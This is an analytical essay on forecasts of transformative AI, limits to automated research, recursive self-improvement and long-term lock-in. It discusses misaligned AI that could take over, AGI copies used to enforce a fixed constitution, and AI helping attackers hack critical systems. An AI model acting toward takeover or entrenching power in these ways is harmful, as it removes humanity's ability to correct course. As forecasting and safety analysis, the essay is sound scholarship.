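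The critics had mixed success. Yudkowsky was right that progress would be faster than Cotra expected. But he suspected that systems built like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, and Alexander finds that no new paradigm of the kind he predicted has yet replaced them. The largest change came in 2024, with models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, had pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few guesses, including the one about algorithms.

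Alexander is reassured by how close the model comes once one or two numbers are corrected. But the date of 2030 matches only what many forecasters now believe, and no such AI has arrived to confirm it. The corrections concern the speed of growth, while the amount of computation PASTA needs is still a guess that five years of growth data cannot test.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

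METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, rather than by comparing machines to brains. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours the following month.

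In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are closer to four months.

These measurements are now reaching their limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March had already lowered recent results by up to 20%. The measure also allows a model to fail half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. And tasks that METR can set and score automatically are more clearly defined than most research, which partly involves working out what the task is.

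According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guesses that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates would be early 2028 and spring 2030. The growth rate matters less than whether a system that completes month-long test tasks half the time could do the work of a scientist. Alexander notes that the horizon needed in practice might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

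### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasts now cover a wide range of dates, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each forecaster defines differently.

The slowest prominent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The forecast concerns AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In another 2026 report, the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

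On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first question requires AI to pass a short list of tests, including an old video game. The second has harder tests and also requires enough skill with robots to assemble a model car.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a median date of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord defines his threshold by AI's effects, and his median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

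| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that does all the work of research (PASTA) | about 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and that doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
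| Metaculus, general AI | A system that passes a set of tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

None of the later entries forecasts PASTA. PASTA could come after AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, if slow laboratory work delays it. It could also come first, because AI does not have to outperform lawyers or therapists to do science. A system that passed every test on the Metaculus list might be no use as a researcher. Ord's threshold is the closest to Karnofsky's, since both concern scientific progress, but doubling the rate of progress is a much smaller change than Karnofsky has in mind.

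The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, but he gives a 10% chance that it will come after 2050. Ord's central 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In a dialogue also called *AI Timelines*, Ege Erdil, who expects AI later than Kokotajlo, objects that Kokotajlo leaves too little room for unexpected problems. In 2025 Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. That now counts as a late forecast, but in 2016 Karnofsky wrote a long essay to defend a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

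### Decades and centuries

Much of this disagreement hardly affects whether transformative AI arrives this century. If AGI in the panel's sense always led to PASTA before 2100, combining the panel's 80% estimate with Karnofsky's later estimates would give a 40% chance that this century is the most important for humanity, and a 20% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. If AGI led to PASTA by then in only three cases out of four, the chances would be 30% and 15%, which are the ends of the range he published in 2021. The panel's answer shows that experts who expect AI relatively late may still expect it well before 2100, but it has the same weaknesses as other surveys, so it cannot show that Karnofsky was right.

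Moving the median forecast from 2032 to 2050 makes the claim about this century only a little less likely, so a sceptic about dates has to argue for a long delay. If PASTA arrived in 2130, the decisive period would be the 22nd century, and Karnofsky's claim about this century would be false. Parfit's claim about the next few centuries would be unaffected, and MacAskill's case for investing would be strong.

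However, people who agree that transformative AI will arrive this century could still give a donor opposite advice on whether to save or spend, depending on the decade they expect. At a 5% return, savings lose expected value if each year brings more than about a 4.8% chance of an event that makes them worthless. A constant 4.8% annual chance puts the median date for that event about 14 years away, around 2040. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which averages about 2% a year and still favours saving. The Metaculus median of 2032 implies nearly 11% a year, which favours spending now.

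If transformative AI arrives within a few years, "century" is also too coarse a unit, because the decisive period would be only a handful of years. If it arrived in 2032, more than two-thirds of the century would still lie ahead, and people living then might have no more influence over the outcome than people in 2200. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that AI at the level he describes will arrive during the present US presidential term and a 35% chance that it will arrive during the next. In either case, the people best placed to influence it would be those who already hold office or run AI companies, and anyone still at school would probably be too late.

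### Arrival and influence

Even if transformative AI is likely to arrive soon, people may not be able to do much about it. The value of a project depends on the chance that AI arrives after the project has had time to work, multiplied by the difference the project would then make. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real influence and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI before then. The risk of being too late therefore reduces a book's expected value by about a fifth, which he considers a modest loss.

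Forecasts of earlier arrival can change which project is better. Suppose new safety rules would take two years to work and raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, while a new research field would take ten years and raise it by three. The table shows the expected gain in percentage points, assuming the same chance of arrival every year and no benefit from a project that is unfinished when AI arrives.

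| Median arrival | Two-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years from now | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 6 years from now | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 25 years from now | 0.95 | 2.27 |

Both projects are worth less when AI arrives sooner. This is easy to overlook because an earlier date also makes the subject feel more urgent. Some people who work on AI risk answer that an early arrival gives each of them more influence, since few others are working on the problem yet and they can plan for a world that still resembles the present one. They do gain this advantage, but it has to outweigh the lost time, and a very early date could leave too little time for anyone outside a few companies to affect the outcome.

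People may also be able to delay transformative AI. Cotra left deliberate halts to AI research out of her forecast, and one of her readers objected that regulation could be one of the most important factors because it might delay progress by 20 years. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, which would help governments limit the supply of computing power if they agreed to. The reader granted that competition between countries might prevent such an agreement. If governments can reach one, the arrival date depends partly on what they decide, and a forecast of 2032 applies only if nobody chooses to slow down.

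## Whether automated research would greatly speed up progress

AI that does research could arrive in 2032 and still leave the century fairly ordinary if it made research only somewhat faster. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, named this as the weakest point in his series. He believes that AI able to do everything research requires would set off an explosion of progress, but asks what would follow if it could do only 99%. The remaining 1% could hold back the rest. For example, AI systems might design experiments that only people could run, or run the experiments themselves but then have to wait for a regulator's approval.

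The same gap weakens the surveys behind Karnofsky's dates. Researchers who forecast when machines would do every task better than people may have pictured slightly less capable machines, or equally capable ones that nobody trusted with important work. Their dates could then be right even if the effects fell far short of what Karnofsky expects. He accepts this, and admits that he never explained how each part of research, including waiting for an experiment to finish, could be sped up or automated.

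### How much a missing 1% matters

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 99 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, those 99 days shrink to 9.9 and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which makes it about nine times as fast. At a hundred times human speed, it takes about two days. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, one day remains, so the project can never go more than 100 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the speed-up is

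1 / (1 − s + s/k),

which approaches 1/(1 − s) as k grows.

If 1% of research work cannot be automated, research can speed up at most a hundredfold, and 100,000 years of progress would take at least 1,000 years. That would rule out Karnofsky's most dramatic claim, that this much progress might take ten years or even one. To fit it into ten years, research would have to go 10,000 times as fast, with no more than 0.01% of the work left unautomated. But a hundredfold speed-up would still fit a century of research into each year, so the objection gives more reason to expect a galactic civilisation to be delayed than to expect the 21st century to stay familiar.

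The example assumes that every project needs its steps in fixed proportions. Economists often use a constant-elasticity model instead, in which extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another:

research output = [s·Xᵖ + (1 − s)·Zᵖ]^(1/p).

Here X is the automated work and Z is the work that AI cannot speed up, each measured as a multiple of its present level, and s is the share of today's costs spent on the automated tasks. p measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At p = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the further p falls below zero, the harder it is to do without either. If p is negative and X grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output cannot exceed (1 − s)^(1/p) times its present level. If s is 99%, that limit is 100 times the present level at p = −1, but only 10 times at p = −2.

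| Automated share | Limit at p = −0.5 | Limit at p = −1 | Limit at p = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 1 million times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

Nobody knows the right value of p for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other in AI research.

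The table also assumes that no more work is done on the remaining tasks than at present. This may be too pessimistic, because people freed by automation could move to those tasks. If research needed only labour and every researcher could do the remaining tasks, automating 99% of the work would put 100 times as many people on the last 1%. Each limit in that row would then be 100 times as high, so the limit at p = −2 would rise from 10 times to 1,000 times. The gain depends largely on what the last 1% consists of, because more people can check more results but cannot make mice age faster or shorten a five-year drug trial.

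### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same formula to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and they use a value of p of about −2.3. Suppose AI did all the work that a person can do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, and did it with infinite productivity. Output would rise by only about 19%. (They give 18%, but their formula yields 19%.)

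That calculation holds everything else constant. The two economists also simulate an economy in which automation spreads from task to task and speeds up research, which produces better machines and more automation. The results depend heavily on how fast machines improve.

- If machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.
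- If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

These simulations are far from precise. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the automation rates it gave them, the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, argues that even Jones's fastest scenario is too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because they think AI will automate work sooner than Jones assumes.

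The simulations support Karnofsky's concession. In the fast one, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and it never explodes if even a small share of those links can't be automated. The simulations also give a reason to doubt that the present will look special as it happens. In the slow one, an economy that eventually explodes follows almost the same path for 75 years as one that eventually stagnates.

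### A narrow loop of chips, energy, robots and mining

Karnofsky replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Each of these helps make more of the others. Hairdressers, courts and hospitals could carry on as before while the supply of energy, materials and computing power grew explosively. He thinks this could give misaligned AI dangerous amounts of energy and materials. It could also lead to digital people, if AI found a way to do neuroscience in simulation or to learn far more from each real experiment.

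The reply is stronger than it may look, because such a loop does not require research to become thousands of times faster. If a system of mines, factories and solar farms could double in size every year without human labour, it would be about a million times as large after 20 years, even with much the same designs.

But every essential part of the loop has to double. If only people could assemble one of the machines a chip factory needed, the factory could grow no faster than the supply of those people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, manufacturing plants, capital equipment and a great deal of energy, and doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The loop would also need land and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American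 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Building in space would avoid local opposition, but someone would still have to build the first probes and launch them from Earth.

So the narrow loop reduces the number of things AI must do, but AI must still automate those things almost completely. Karnofsky acknowledges this when he admits that he has given only an intuition for why bottlenecks would not slow progress. He expects closer study to support him, partly because the people he has talked to seem well informed.

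### When gains in research feed on themselves

Bottlenecks limit how far automation can raise the pace of research. The pace then keeps rising only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose researchers make their algorithms 10% more efficient, and the resulting AI does enough research to find a further 8%. That 8% leads to another 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink with each round and add up to about 50%. If the first 10% had led to 12% instead, each gain would have been larger than the last.

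Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors express this as a condition. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI improves faster and faster even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Leaving aside any gains from a growing economy, this happens when

(return to research) × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1.

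Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Effort gained from capability is how much research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the last term is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become 1% more efficient.

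The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Under the condition above, he was too confident, because each improvement could be so much harder than the last that progress slowed even if AI did all the research. An explosion could also happen while people still did part of the work, since the product could exceed one even then.

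Even if automated research did speed up progress, the acceleration could be brief. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Computing power could set a similar limit. Some recent improvements in algorithms help mainly the largest models, so better algorithms might be of little use without more chips to run them on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If each round of improvement took two years, progress would build up slowly even if each round were larger than the last.

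### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a bolder claim than Karnofsky's. As he defines it, the hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis.

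- A long period of such growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
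- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as in the example of the 100-day project.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best steady, linear gains.

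Thorstad finds the main arguments on the other side too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Bostrom assumes that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed to keep chips improving at their usual pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

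Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept that ideas become harder to find. By the estimate they use, 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity in the American economy by only about 0.32%. But they argue that if AI could replace human workers, investment would expand every input to production, including researchers, and so restore the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes.

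Suppose an economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research. If the extra machines and workers alone would double output, the extra ideas raise the total to 2^1.32, or about 2.5 times. The economy can then afford to more than double its inputs again, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1,

where β is the percentage by which output rises when all the machines and workers increase by 1%. Anything above 0.68 is enough. At β = 0.6, doubling everything would raise output only 1.9 times, and growth would slow down.

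Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion. But the calculation assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work, which Karnofsky's own objection calls into question. The calculation answers Thorstad's point about ideas but not his point about bottlenecks. It also concerns economic output, which could grow very fast without any machine becoming vastly more intelligent than people.

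Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by economic growth above 30% a year before 2100. They report that Davidson, in a 2021 study of economic growth, tentatively gave a 30% chance of growth that fast this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. At 30% a year, the economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 20 years at today's pace.

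Thorstad's point about hardware depends on the choice of scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one score, which has risen by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. In points, this is the linear growth he describes. But the scale does not show whether 15 points is a small gain or a large one. An explosion depends on how much research an AI system can do with the extra points, and neither Thorstad nor his opponents had measured that.

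His strongest arguments are against an intelligence explosion within days or months. For example, he observes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most versions of the singularity hypothesis. That would be fast enough for Karnofsky's argument, which requires only a transformation within the century. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI quickly enough to matter for safety.

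### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Most evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites public results from CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing old results is much easier than finding new ones.

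The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the people checking the code Claude writes are now the company's bottleneck, and that Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law.

The companies' own tests of AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

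*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out, but four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that AI's ideas were rated highly compared with people's. These ratings do not show whether the ideas would work. The table gives results that Cunningham and colleagues collected, most of them self-reported.

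| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Choosing between options in AI research | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time | Anthropic's own test |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | About 4 times higher with AI | Staff's own estimates |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times higher with AI | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
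| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own count |
| Four attempts at autonomous research | Weaknesses in both judgement and execution | Study by Trehan and Chopra |

Code and computing power are inputs to research, and a company can increase both without making discoveries faster. People also judge their own productivity poorly. A 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, although they were using much weaker systems than those of 2026.

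### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine some of these figures to test their condition. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. If one point on the Epoch index counts as one unit of (logarithmic) capability, the capability gained from algorithms is about 6.5. The product then exceeds one only if each extra point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

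To estimate how much each point adds, they use Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Gains of 15% per point would have made staff about nine times as productive, so on these figures the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

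The paper calls a fourfold gain very likely too high. If AI only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, each point would have added about 4%. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff do not provide.

However, other inputs could reverse this conclusion. In one cited estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's staff. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

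The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Productivity would still have quadrupled if the first ten points had raised it by only 40% in total and the last six by about 19% each. So the loop could have passed the threshold recently without the average showing it. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

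They expect such an acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms. Biology, robotics and mining would lag behind because their results take longer and are harder to verify, so economic growth might change little at first. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits, since damage to one part of a process can be enough to make the whole process fail. An AI system far better than any person at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it could run a mine. Karnofsky's route through misaligned AI could therefore open years before his route through digital people, which depends on advances in neuroscience.

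## Whether choices made this century would last

Misaligned AI or digital people could take over this century and still have little effect on the distant future if what they established were soon replaced. Karnofsky claims that this century matters over billions of years, so his argument requires effects that last for a good part of that time. Suppose people today change how society is run, and each later century has a 1% chance of erasing the change. It would then last 100 centuries on average, or 10,000 years, which is only a thousandth of 1% of a billion years.

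In November 2021 Karnofsky named lock-in as the second weak point of his series and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". It relied on informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy, and had no technical report like those supporting the AI forecasts. He considers this gap less serious than his doubts about full automation. The prospect of lock-in frightens him, though he can imagine good versions, such as permanent protection for human rights.

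### Why past regimes did not last

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Karnofsky asks why they failed, and the most obvious reason is that they died. A lot changes when a ruler passes power to children or allies, and over long periods this happens many times. Digital people need not age, and medicine might also stop ageing in ordinary humans. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

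An immortal ruler could still change his mind, but MacAskill expects that people will also become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind, and could give himself a preference for staying that way.

Societies also change because each generation replaces the last. Karnofsky expects a very productive society to fill its territory quickly, and if nobody died there would be little room for newcomers. MacAskill adds that whoever creates new beings could choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to watch his subjects if he had designed them never to want to rebel. The same power could stop moral views from changing in a free society. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way,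 well-meaning parents who design their children to share their values could end it.

Governments have also had limited control over events in their territory. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, explains that governments fall when people with enough local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government tries to stop people from discussing rebellion by controlling schools and news media and by hiding spies among the population. It applies these methods even more thoroughly to its own officials. Karnofsky's extreme case is a society of digital people, in which whoever controlled the server could observe and alter everything, and could copy themselves to act as guards.

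Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that technology will solve dictatorships' problem of keeping control. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will distort it, and machine learning cannot recover the truth from distorted data. It may also add biases, which are harder to correct where nobody can criticise the government openly. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will soon make existing dictatorships permanent. It has less force against a regime whose citizens are digital people running on its own servers, because the regime could inspect them directly, but it would have to depend on ordinary officials until it reached that point.

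Droughts, epidemics and shortages have brought down regimes in the past. Advanced technology could predict and manage most of these, and digital people would need few resources. MacAskill adds that new inventions have often upset the existing order. These upsets would stop at what he calls technological maturity, when a society has discovered essentially everything it can.

Finally, many governments have not wanted to keep things as they are. Elected leaders usually try to improve their voters' lives, but Karnofsky suspects that they will be more tempted by lock-in once there is less left to improve. He also points out that a society that remains open to change keeps getting new chances to choose lock-in, while one that has locked itself in may never get a chance to leave. If an open society had a 1% chance per decade of choosing lock-in, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within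 1,000 years. If digital people lived 100 times as fast as humans, they could go through 1,000 years of politics in a single decade. The calculation assumes that lock-in works and that open societies never find a lasting defence against it.

### How digital error correction would work

Removing a source of change for a century is much easier than removing it for a billion years. Karnofsky answers with digital error correction, an idea he takes from Riedel's notes. A government would keep several copies of everything important and use them to reverse any unwanted change.

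Suppose a government stores its constitution in ten places. Each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in any year, and at the end of the year the government replaces the damaged copies from an intact one. The government loses the text only if all ten copies are damaged in the same year, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion years, the chance of losing it is about one in a hundred billion.

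A text does nothing unless someone interprets and enforces it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI could do this competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. MacAskill summarises the procedure for a government with no rivals:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the power to do so, for instance by designing all police and military AI to obey the constitution.
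3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goal.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means.

The procedure requires a solution to the alignment problem, since an AGI with a slightly wrong goal would preserve that mistake too. The ten-copy calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. A war, a flaw common to all ten or sabotage by the people who repair them could destroy every copy at once. If the chance of such an event were only one in a million per year, the constitution would last a million years on average but would have practically no chance of lasting a billion. The combined yearly risk would have to be as low as one in a billion to give it even a 37% chance of lasting that long.

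Error correction therefore handles accidental decay well but deliberate attack poorly. Still, a million years is more than three times as long as humans have existed, and a choice that lasted that long would matter far more than any in recorded history.

### Competition between societies

Even a government with complete control at home could face attack from abroad. According to Karnofsky, Hanson emphasises this point in criticising lock-in. Better technology gives rival governments no obvious reason to stop attacking each other or bargaining under the threat of attack, so competition could keep the world changing indefinitely. Hanson also expects competition to make populations grow until almost everyone alive has to work constantly just to survive.

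Karnofsky replies that competition might end in any of three ways. In one, the first developer of PASTA wins outright, because a lead of a few months could become the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress. Research would have to run about 1,000 times as fast as today for a three-month lead to equal 250 years of progress. If bottlenecks limited the speed-up to 100 times, the same lead would equal 25 years, which might still be enough to win a war.

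However, a single winner might not stay united. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a government on one side would learn of a rebellion on the other long after it had succeeded or failed. Karnofsky also concedes, in a footnote to the Cold Takes series, that a species from another galaxy could disrupt a galactic civilisation that had not yet spread through the whole accessible universe.

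Alternatively, the major powers, aware of this danger, might divide the galaxy between them and promise to respect each other's borders. MacAskill thinks AI could enforce such a treaty if each side could verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to it. This would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. The parties would also have to keep checking each other's distant colonies, where new weapons could be ready long before an inspector's report reached home.

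Choices made this century could also last if defence is easier than attack once people have settled in space. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them, but he thinks the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when there was nothing left to invent. The first owners of each star system could then keep it indefinitely. Nearly everything would go to the most powerful groups of the time if settlers could claim whatever they reached first, or to the richest if governments held an auction.

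He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. The galaxy could therefore be divided surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, though someone would first have to build machinery to collect that much energy.

Karnofsky needs only one of the three to happen, and he claims only that they might. His replies show that competition could end, but they do little to show how likely that is. Secure borders would keep out only foreign enemies, so a society that wanted lasting stability would still have to deal with every internal source of change.

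### Three possible long-run futures

Karnofsky then divides the possible futures into three kinds. In the first, which he calls full discretionary lock-in, a government or coalition fixes whatever features of society it chooses. In the second, competition continues but has predictable results, because the most productive and aggressive beings end up filling most of the galaxy. The third is true dynamism, in which later events remain unpredictable and important, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two.

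He suggests that this century could be the most important for all intelligent life if it determines which of the three outcomes comes about, even if that outcome is true dynamism. Suppose all three are equally likely today and people secure true dynamism. Later events might be enormously interesting, but he would still consider securing that future the most important development of all time, because one of the other two outcomes could have shaped the galaxy instead.

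This argument works only if the choice is final. If people defeated a would-be world dictator in 2080 and another could try in 2180, they would have postponed the decision, and a later century might settle it. Karnofsky's own asymmetry makes this problem worse, because an open society remains at risk of lock-in. To make this century decisive, people would have to establish lasting protections against both permanent rule and unrestrained competition. Those protections would themselves be a kind of lock-in, so the case for his third future still depends on showing that institutions can last.

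If competition will predictably prevail whatever anyone does, there was never a choice among three futures. The century in which it took hold would still mark the start of a new era, but the people living then would have had no more power over the result than anyone else.

### How soon permanence could begin

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have lasting effects. An intelligence explosion could concentrate power in one country or alliance. It would bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that are easy to make, and these would give governments a reason to build systems of surveillance and control. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have more to gain from staying in power.

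He expects some of them to try, because powerful people often have. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot also killed opponents to secure their rule. But all three regimes eventually fell, so history is better evidence that rulers want permanence than that they can achieve it.

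MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that the necessary technology need not exist at the start. A world government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Reaching a billion years this way takes 27 periods. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all would be only about 6%. If the risk started at 10% but halved with each new period, the chance would be about 81%. MacAskill's idea therefore depends on rulers becoming much better at holding power as the periods lengthen.

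It also makes the present look less special. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have shaped the very distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have moved history in a direction they wanted. The direction of their influence would have been fairly predictable, even though nobody in 1787 could have foreseen AI. This would count against Karnofsky's dismissal of earlier generations' influence as chaotic.

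### What people now could improve

MacAskill says an effect matters in the way longtermists need only if it could easily have turned out otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good people should expect the distant future to be. He calls this persistent path-dependence and prefers the term to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody could leave. A ruler who could change society but never wants to would have the same effect. Finnveden and his co-authors also define lock-in broadly, as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature will turn out in the long run.

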